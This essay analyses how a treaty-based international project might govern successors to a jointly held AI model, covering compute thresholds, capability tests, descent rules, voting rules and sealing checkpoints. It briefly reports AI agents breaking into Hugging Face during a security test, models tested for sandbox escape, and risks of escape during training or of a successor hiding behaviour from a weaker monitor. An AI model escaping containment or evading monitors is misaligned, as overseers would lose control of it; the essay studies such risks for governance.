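*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the amount of computation needed to reach a certain level of performance. It improves every year, so a fixed compute limit covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today takes C₀ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

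Published values of *r* differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found about 3 for 2012 to 2023, considering only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds about 6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and guesses 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16 or about 60, depending on how it averages trend lines drawn through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

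Here is what these rates would do to MacAskill's limit by January 2028, two years after he proposed it:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁷ run two years earlier | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 months |
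| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2 months |

At a factor of 6, the necessary run would be only a little larger than GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027, enough for more than five successors a day, all far below the limit. At a factor of 60, the run would fall below even the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling of a much stricter treaty, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Efficiency also helps a developer that stays just under 10²⁷ FLOP. With only the factors of 3 and 6, its permitted run in January 2028 would be worth between 9 × 10²⁷ and 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP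 at 2026 efficiency.

The MIRI researcher separates two things that people call algorithmic progress: how quickly better methods push the frontier forward, and how quickly followers reach a known level with less computation. The second matters to custodians because a model that only matches the held one is already a successor. Followers have advantages, since they know the level is reachable and can train on the leader's answers, so custodians should probably plan for a row with a rate above 3.

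The figure of 60 is much less secure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* checks it against two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the computation and scored higher, which implies progress of about 40 times a year. A critic in the comments objects that the method gives anything from almost no progress to a factor of many thousands, depending on the level of capability, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. When the researcher removed two models that the critic thought wasteful, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The two disagree far more about the method than about the conclusion. For one level of capability, the critic forecast a reduction of about 13 times in a year, and the researcher forecast 20.

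A treaty that capped the size of training runs might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In Epoch AI's review, the transformer's advantage over the older design grows from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If runs stopped growing, developers would make fewer gains of this kind. This is weak evidence on which to base a treaty, though, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. Much of the recent progress may also have come from better training data, which a cap on size would not restrict. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would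 have to restrict some of the research as well.

To counter the erosion, MacAskill proposes letting the project move the limit. The draft treaty does not list this among the major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so a simple majority would apparently be enough, and the United States has 52 percent. Even at a factor of 3, the limit would have to fall to about 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so the project would be reviewing dozens of models that had long since fallen behind the frontier.

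### When the successor is the smaller run

A limit on size rests on the assumption that better models take more computation to train. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was the better model.

The explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pre-training it on text. Most developers used to use about a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to gain so much more from post-training that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI could have replaced $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI chose the smaller model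 because it was under pressure from rivals and had neither the time nor the data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 also took about a fifth of the computation of Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier and performed about as well. That puts GPT-5 near 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of MacAskill's limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that if OpenAI had kept to its earlier rate of growth, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone. MacAskill's limit would therefore have covered the GPT-5 that people expected, but not the one OpenAI built. A rule covering every run larger than the held model's would also have missed GPT-5 if states held GPT-4.5, which took more computation.

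Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would take more computation than GPT-4.5, because labs would learn to scale up post-training too. If so, a size limit works while developers scale up a known method but fails when they find a new one, which is when custodians would most want a warning.

Some of the gains also come after training. A developer can have a finished model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps 10²⁴ if it works this way. It surveys existing compute thresholds, including those in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that none creates duties for running a model. Barnett offers the partial reassurance that dangerous amounts of such computation may be possible only on large clusters, which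 inspectors would be watching anyway.

### A test of capability

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill criticises most proposals for an international project, including his own, for giving the project a monopoly on all frontier training above some size. This prohibits the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. He would limit the monopoly to runs that exceed the FLOP threshold and aim at AI that can either meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

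He singles out AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from it. Once AI can do all AI research, he expects progress to become so fast that systems go from easy to control to very hard to control with little time to respond, and a small lead could become a decisive advantage. Other AI abilities would give people more time or better judgement, and he mentions forecasting, policy advice, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could encourage these through grants, prizes and promises to buy.

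MacAskill describes two ways to apply the test. Companies could need permission for every run above the threshold, and would get it if the project trusts them, they accept oversight, and they agree not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Or there could be no permits, and it would be illegal to use a run of that size to make a system that meaningfully improves that automation. He considers permits more restrictive and the prohibition riskier. The draft treaty uses permits, but its condition on members' runs mentions only AI research, not chip design or pathogens, so a model that was good at designing pathogens could pass that check.

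He makes a reasonable case that companies would accept the narrower monopoly. They could still do advanced work and profit from it, and countries outside the project would have less reason to build rival industries. He adds that some abilities are even better to have when a rival has them too, since an AI that finds good treaties is more useful when both parties consult one.

On enforcement, he argues that runs above the threshold are so expensive that only a handful of companies would attempt them. The project could audit models regularly during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. Breaking the rule would mean risking jail or a ban on further training for only one kind of product. He compares the vagueness of the line to that of financial fraud, which is illegal although no law lists every way to commit it.

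The comparison with fraud cases makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is. Courts decide fraud cases after the event and can order repayment, but they cannot undo the training of a model that others have already copied. The "handful of companies" also depends on a high compute threshold. If the project lowers the threshold to keep up with algorithmic efficiency, the monopoly would affect dozens of companies. If the project leaves it unchanged, more runs aimed at automating AI research will escape the monopoly, because a run has to meet both conditions to be covered. By January 2028, at an efficiency factor of 6, a company could train the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and openly aim it at automating AI research without being covered.

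MacAskill admits two difficulties. The list of prohibited abilities may leave out something dangerous, and third parties may be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example by fine-tuning it. He thinks these problems may turn out to be too hard, but that the benefits of helpful AI could justify a little more risk. Barnett would instead forbid every catastrophically dangerous model, which he defines as one that can do catastrophic harm, can substantially help to develop a model that does, or could be modified into either. A test on his terms would have to examine every model after a determined attempt to modify it. This would be a much better test, but hardly any capable general model would pass it.

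### Whether the line can still be drawn

A reader commenting on MacAskill's note asks how to define "AI that can meaningfully autonomously do AI R&D", since a bright line seems hard to draw. Figures from 2026 make the question more pressing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also depends on which tasks the company chooses to hand over, so it is an imperfect guide to what another laboratory could do with the same model.

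If leading a quarter of a laboratory's research counts as meaningful automation, Anthropic reached that threshold by August. A prohibition would then cover every new general model that is at least as good at research as those already in use. In practice, that would include nearly all frontier training, which is the blanket ban MacAskill set out to avoid.

The line could instead lie at full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines this as the point at which AI could replace each member of a company's research staff with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. Claude's 26 percent under supervision is far short of that. But a rule that waits for such a system would take effect only once the acceleration MacAskill fears could begin.

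A percentage in between, say 10, would have been easy to write into a treaty in February, but Anthropic would have exceeded it within six months and found out only by watching a finished model at work. OpenAI's "High" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra for AI self-improvement has a similar drawback, because the company sets the scale and assigns the rating.

Custodians might do better to compare new models with the sealed one. Before sealing a model, they could record how it performs on a secret set of research tasks, and later give the same tasks to checkpoints of any large run. A checkpoint that did as well would count as a successor, however people interpreted "meaningful". The tasks would go out of date as models improved, and a developer could delay training a model on research skills until the audits were over. Still, the test follows directly from the definition of a successor and doesn't require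 agreement on when automation becomes dangerous.

### Descent from the held model

Descent from the shared model is the trigger most closely connected to custody. Under the draft treaty, the project owns the models it produces, so its members could reasonably claim anything built from them. A descent rule would stop a member from using its share in the common model to make a better private one.

The simplest case is further training of the held weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of pre-training. For a held model the size of Grok 4, that would be under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far too little to trigger a size limit. The improvement can still be large. Epoch AI's review cites a 2023 estimate that individual advances in post-training usually improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in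 training computation would. Custodians with a split key are well placed to notice further training, because they have to unlock the weights first. But they would not notice if the original developer had kept a late checkpoint and continued training from it.

But most fine-tuning is trivial. A health ministry that adapts the model to its own forms has not made a successor, and a rule that counted such adaptations as successors would swamp the founders with requests. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions as separate models in its survey, and cites discussions in Europe that would exempt them as long as they do not "significantly modify" the risk of the original. Someone would still have to judge what is significant, which again requires the test of capability.

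Training a new model on the held model's answers, known as distillation, is harder to trace and can take much less computation. Epoch AI's review describes DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computation. Distillation alone generally brings a model up to its teacher's level and no further, but even that is a problem for custodians who want to keep an ability out of other hands.

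The MIRI researcher points out that public information often doesn't show whether a developer distilled a model. If the held model serves customers, its answers will end up in emails and on web pages, and later, unintentionally, in other companies' training data. He also expects developers to routinely use existing models to write training examples and do some of the research and engineering. If help with research and engineering counts as descent, Anthropic's next model descends from the Claude that led a quarter of the work. A strict rule would then cover almost every frontier model, while a lenient one would miss the most useful forms of help.

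A treaty could combine descent with size. Epoch AI raises, but doesn't settle, the question of whether a small model's training computation should include that of a larger model whose answers it learned from. The treaty could include it by adding to each run's total the FLOP of any model whose weights or answers the run used. A student trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the answers of a 10²⁷ FLOP model would then be over the limit. This would close the two routes to a copy that take the least computation, but it would also put the health ministry over the limit unless the treaty exempted small changes.

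No definition of descent covers a rival model trained from scratch without using the held model. As far as anyone knows, most of the models that overtook GPT-5 were trained this way. A rule based on descent can protect the members from one another, but a group that also fears outsiders needs one of the other triggers as well.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|
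| Fixed limit on size | Models that reach the same level with less computation, through better methods, distillation or longer reasoning | Large runs for harmless purposes, and in time many models well behind the frontier |
| Limit that falls with efficiency | New methods that nobody has measured yet | Dozens of ordinary models a year, and more each year |
| Capability alone | Abilities that are not on the list, or that a developer adds after the audits | General models that do research well only because they program well |
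| Size and capability together | Dangerous models from runs below the limit | Fewer harmless runs than either condition alone |
| Further training of the held weights | Independent models, and training from a checkpoint that the developer kept | Minor adaptations by members, unless the rule exempts them |
| Training on the held model's answers | Independent models, and distillation that left no record | Models whose training data included some of the answers by accident |

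## Authorizing a successor, from application to custody of the new weights

Once a training run falls under a rule, somebody has to decide whether it may go ahead. Suppose the nine founders in MacAskill's plan jointly hold a model, and the company that works for them wants to train a better one. It asks to use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times what the held model took, on 200,000 chips. These numbers are invented but plausible for such a project. The founders will have to judge an application and a safety case, vote, monitor the training, and vote again. MacAskill's draft treaty covers some of these steps. For the others, the best material comes from a plan for a US government project, companies' own safety procedures, and proposals that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published on 30 November 2026.

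### What the company discloses

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share what they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a run begins. The list includes the start and end dates, the FLOP, a description of the training data, the expected capabilities, and the plan for spotting surprises during the run. It also includes the computing cluster's site and owner, the security measures, and the outside testers and how many weeks they will have. Belfield thinks the paperwork would cost little compared with the run, since the company must know all this anyway.

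Custodians would also need entries stating the purpose of the run, on which MacAskill's narrower monopoly depends, and listing every model whose weights or answers the company will use. Without the list, the founders could not tell whether the new model descends from the one they hold.

The founders could check several entries against one another. If each of the 200,000 chips sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run will take about 174 days. If the company has booked the cluster for 250 days, it would have to explain the other 76, which are enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Broken machines and safety tests might account for some of that time, but so might a second, undeclared run above the treaty's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Belfield would also compare the amount of data and the expected capability, because a model's performance varies with its computation and data in regular ways, known as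 scaling laws.

The capability forecast is the weakest entry in the application. Belfield concedes that nobody can predict capability perfectly, and a company that wants quick approval has a reason to guess low. The founders could remove much of that incentive by treating the forecast as a ceiling, so that if the model exceeded it during training, the run would stop until the company had applied again.

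Nine governments would read the application, which is itself a security problem. Belfield proposes that a company state publicly only that its security is sufficient, and give governments the details, such as its rating on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In a joint project, all nine governments would receive those details. The draft treaty also invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy shares in the project, so the applicant's competitors could be part-owners of the body that reads its plans. These shareholders would have no vote, but the project would need a rule to stop them from seeing applications.

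### Arguing that a run is safe before it begins

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries developed the practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to development, including designing, training and fine-tuning a model. The developer would then have to explain why it is safe enough to create the model as well as to release it.

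At the start of a training run there is no model to test, so the company has to argue that even a badly behaved model could do little harm from inside its containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes this approach. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and outside release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it relies heavily on containment. It trains frontier models inside sandboxes that restrict what they may do. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

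OpenAI restructured its systems in this way after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation the following month. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitors its frontier models in most settings where people use them.

A safety case for the example run might make four claims:

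1. The model cannot get out of the cluster.
2. Nobody can steal the weights.
3. Testers will notice a dangerous ability before the model can use it.
4. Someone will stop the run when they do.

OpenAI has evidence for the first claim. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries, or contact agents outside their sandbox. But these exercises test the containment against existing models, and the run is meant to produce a stronger one. The fourth claim depends on institutions, so no laboratory test can establish it.

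The company that writes the safety case also wants it approved. This arrangement has gone badly in aviation, which has far more experience. In 2006 a Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious design flaws, largely because they already assumed the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's reviews stay within its own organisation. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

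Custodians would want people who do not work for the applicant to review the application. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes independent review for a project under US government control. A board of technical experts would approve or reject new training runs, and Congress would make its decisions binding. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at every checkpoint. Nine governments could appoint a board like this, but they would have to agree on whether it decides or advises. MacAskill's draft gives the decisions to governments.

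### The vote to start

Under the draft treaty published by Forethought, countries vote in proportion to their shares. The United States has 52 percent and the other eight founders together have 15 percent. Countries in good standing share 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale to other members. Major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, include the choice of the company that does the work, the deployment of a model, the release of weights, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, so it appears to need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

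That fits MacAskill's bargain, which leaves most questions to Washington. But a training run creates what the other eight founders joined to control. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before training is complete. A vote against deployment would then come too late.

The other founders have some indirect influence over whether a training run starts. They can try to block the choice of contractor. The project must also follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that tighten as models become more capable. Adopting that policy takes a supermajority, so the other founders could insist that it include conditions for starting a run. However, an ordinary majority would apparently then judge whether a particular application meets those conditions.

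The two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks, depending on which shares count toward the total. The last column of this table assumes that the eight other founders hold equal shares, which the draft does not specify.

| Shares that count | Total points | United States | United States and the eight other founders | Other founders the United States needs for two thirds, if nobody else agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
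| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | 8 |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | 5 |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | 0 |

If all shares count, the United States and the other founders together have a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds they need. If a single founder with 1.875 percent refused, the others would fall below two thirds and have to find the missing votes among the buyers or the countries in good standing.

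The third row matters most. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote with them. If companies buy all 23 points and the project leaves their voteless shares out of the total, the United States has 52 votes of 77, or 67.5 percent, and can take every major decision alone. Even 22 points would be enough. The same could happen on the first day, because the project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States starts with a two-thirds majority and loses that majority only as other countries buy in. The draft contains no rule on either point. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote at all, since the treaty promises non-members a share of the profits but no influence.

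The main text of MacAskill's proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore have to persuade five of the other eight, however the shares were counted. The treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. MacAskill may just have shortened his own rule, but governments sign treaty texts, and under this one a few share sales could remove the other founders' veto. One added sentence would restore the founders' condition, and another would add the start of a large training run to the list of major decisions. The second change has a bigger drawback, since any four founders could then block a run while a rival outside the project went ahead.

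### Permission to use the held model

The company will probably want the held model's help in building its successor. The founders should decide separately whether to allow this, because a model that writes the code and designs the experiments makes the work faster and harder for people to follow. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

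The founders have more control over this step than over the start of a run, because the company cannot use a sealed model until six of them release their key parts. They could also argue that this step needs a two-thirds vote, because the draft treats deploying a model as a major decision and *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment. But the key parts unlock the model for every purpose. If the project already sells access to the model, it is running all day, and the contractor's researchers could send it their questions along with everyone else's. The founders would need records of who uses the model and for what, and inspectors who read them.

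Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board limit the authority AI systems have in research and oversee them more closely as they speed that research up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a simpler rule in his essay of 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the rule as requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei says it may lengthen this.

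The length of the wait makes a large difference at the current pace of releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A 14-day wait would take up less than a fifth of that time, and a 60-day wait would leave about two and a half weeks. After 90 days the successor would already be out, so the older model could contribute only to the model after that. This comparison is rough because companies work on several generations at once, but it suggests that Anthropic's wait delays the model's help without preventing much of it.

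The exemption for safety work could become the main way around the rule. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could describe much of its ordinary development as safety research. The rule would also have to cover models outside custody. Otherwise the contractor could rent a competitor's model while it waits the full 90 days for the one in custody.

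### Tests while the model trains

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to report regularly, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. They would also report each time effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better methods, grows by a set factor. She found in 2025 that OpenAI used a factor of 2, Anthropic 4 and Google DeepMind 6.

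In the example, the run is ten times as large as the held model's. If methods have not improved, it passes twice the held model's computation around day 35, four times around day 69 and eight times around day 139, so OpenAI's factor of 2 would produce three reports. Anthropic's factor of 4 would produce one report, around day 69, and Google DeepMind's factor of 6 would produce one around day 104. A run only three times as large would trigger one report under OpenAI's factor and none under the other two. A factor of 2 seems the largest that the custodians of a dangerous model should accept.

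Testers can easily underestimate a model before post-training, because much of what it can do is hidden until someone trains it to follow instructions and reason at length. They would have to copy the checkpoint, briefly post-train the copy, and then test it. The company would rather use that computation for the training run, so the founders should set aside a fixed share for tests when they approve the application.

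Hastings-Woodhouse wants the company to report an ability well before it is dangerous enough to justify a pause. At formal checkpoints, the company would need a new safety case before continuing. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and an employee who disagreed with a decision could argue against it anonymously through a representative. She also recommends an urgent-warning channel like CRITIC, a US government system for intelligence reports that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A warning about a model in training would have to reach nine capitals.

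The draft treaty contains no procedure for stopping a run that the project has approved. A majority could presumably stop it, but the United States holds the majority. The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, New Zealand could stop a run that the United States had started, but it would hesitate to do so over a doubtful test result, since the switch would presumably also turn off the held model for everyone who uses it. Inspectors with the power to pause a single run, and a board to which the company could appeal within a few days, would be more useful.

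### A limit measured in perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that the whole industry agree in advance on when to stop. Developers would limit how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people, and raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the evidence would concern monitorability, or how reliably overseers can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Altman and Brockman chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

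They think the most promising measure for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Take *n* tokens of text that the model did not see in training, and let *p₁* to *pₙ* be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

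log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is 1.15 and its perplexity 3.16, so it is about as uncertain as someone who has to choose among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives the same tokens 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has a log-perplexity of 0.73 and a perplexity of 2.07. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0 and 1.

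OpenAI reports log-perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

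Perplexity would have some advantages for custodians. Pre-training works by lowering it, so testers can measure it at any checkpoint, long before they could run a full set of other tests. Unlike a FLOP count, it also reflects improvements in methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better guide than computation alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

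Comparing perplexity scores across companies is harder, because two scores are comparable only if both models read the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Custodians could address it more easily than rival companies could, by keeping a secret text, running every checkpoint on it themselves, and calculating the score per character instead of per token.

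The more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Even the earlier GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. If a group of states had held GPT-4 and watched only perplexity, they would not have counted GPT-5.2 as a successor.

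A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. A company could leave out of its training data the kind of text it expects in the test, or stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on post-training. Pachocki adds that no model can reach a score of zero, because any text is partly unpredictable, and that nobody knows how much. As models approach this unknown floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. A limit that looked cautious could then allow a model far more capable than the previous one.

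Altman and Brockman have not proposed where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot. Under shared custody, the founders' inspectors could do the checking, and a company that exceeded the limit could be penalized, for example by losing its contract. Choosing the limit is harder, since Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Amodei also wants capability thresholds set by a qualified agency, but Diario TI notes that he has not proposed any values either.

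### Sealing the weights while they grow

If the founders take custody only when the company releases the successor, the company has a readable copy of the weights for months. In the example, the training run passes the total computation used to train the held model around day 17 of 174. A partly trained model usually performs worse than a finished one that took the same computation, so the company would have a model that performs as well as the held one somewhat later than day 17, but still long before the run ends. The founders would therefore have to take custody starting with the first checkpoint.

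The founders would not have to be present each time the company saves a checkpoint if they used public-key encryption, in which one key locks a file and a different key unlocks it. They could create a pair of keys, split the unlocking key among themselves, and put the locking key on the cluster, which would encrypt every checkpoint as it saved it. They would then have to meet only to open a checkpoint, for example for the tests on days 35, 69 and 139.

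This leaves two readable copies, the weights in the chips' memory and the latest checkpoint. The weights in memory have to stay readable while training continues. The cluster has to reload the checkpoint whenever machines fail, which happens often on 200,000 chips, and the run would barely progress if each restart needed the consent of six governments. The founders could allow the cluster to keep one readable checkpoint at a time and overwrite it with the next. Inspectors would have to make sure that nothing else left the cluster unencrypted, and an engineer with access to the machines would remain the most likely source of a leak.

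Early custody also changes who can resume a run. If somebody stops the training and inspectors erase the readable copies, only sealed checkpoints remain, and the company needs six founders to continue. The United States could not restart the run alone, even though it could start it alone. But any four founders could delay a restart over an unrelated dispute, perhaps about trade, while the chips stood idle.

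The draft treaty would not give the founders custody of every successor, because a member that trains its own model under a permit does not have to hand over the weights. That model could surpass the jointly held one at everything except AI research and still belong to the member. To get custody of all successors, the founders would have to make handing over the weights a condition of the permit.

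### The vote to deploy

By the time the founders vote on deployment, they have a finished model to examine. Under the standard in the draft treaty's preamble, the project must have tested its models extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and the models must not be able to help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. Nobody should be able to steal them, even in a cyberattack by a state, or realistically alter them to make them unsafe. A capable model would be unlikely to meet the last condition if outsiders had its weights, because fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. The safety case for deployment would therefore depend partly on custody of the weights.

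Some of the evidence should exist long before this vote. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. If states took custody of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is rated "Critical" for computer security, and adopted these rules, they would have to expect the same rating for its successor and have the safeguards in place during its training.

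The governments that vote on deployment would also earn money from it. The United States would receive 52 percent of the profits and bear the same share of the cost of a delay. Amodei's proposal separates the two roles. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. A joint project could give the same power to an expert board that holds no shares in the project.

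The key parts provide another check. Even if share sales gave the United States two thirds of the votes, it would still need five other founders to unlock the weights, provided that the founders had sealed them before the vote. The cryptography would then take the place of the condition that the appendix leaves out. But it could also lead to a standoff if founders that lost the vote refused to release their key parts, and the draft has no rule on whether refusing would breach the treaty.

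The founders could vote against deploying the successor, just as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. They would still have to guard a model more dangerous than the one in use, and the pressure to use it would grow as rivals caught up.

### What happens to the older model

After a successful vote, the founders hold two models, and they have good reasons to keep the older one for a while. If the successor behaves badly once millions of people use it, they can return to the older model. Testers also compare later checkpoints against it. It could monitor the successor's actions too, since its behaviour is more familiar, although a weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides.

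The founders could eventually publish the older model's weights, which takes a two-thirds vote under the draft. Nobody can undo publication, so the safest time is after openly available models have matched the older model, which took about eight months in GPT-5's case. The founders would have to compare the models field by field, because a model that is ordinary in most fields may still be unusually good at designing pathogens.

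Destroying the older model takes no vote. If four founders erase their key parts, the remaining five cannot decrypt the file, and the model is lost unless someone has kept a readable copy. Any four founders can therefore destroy a model that the other five want to keep, whether deliberately or through carelessness. Each founder could store a spare copy of its part, but a thief would then have more places to look. Each successor would also give the founders another nine parts to look after.

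## Stopping unauthorized training by members and outsiders

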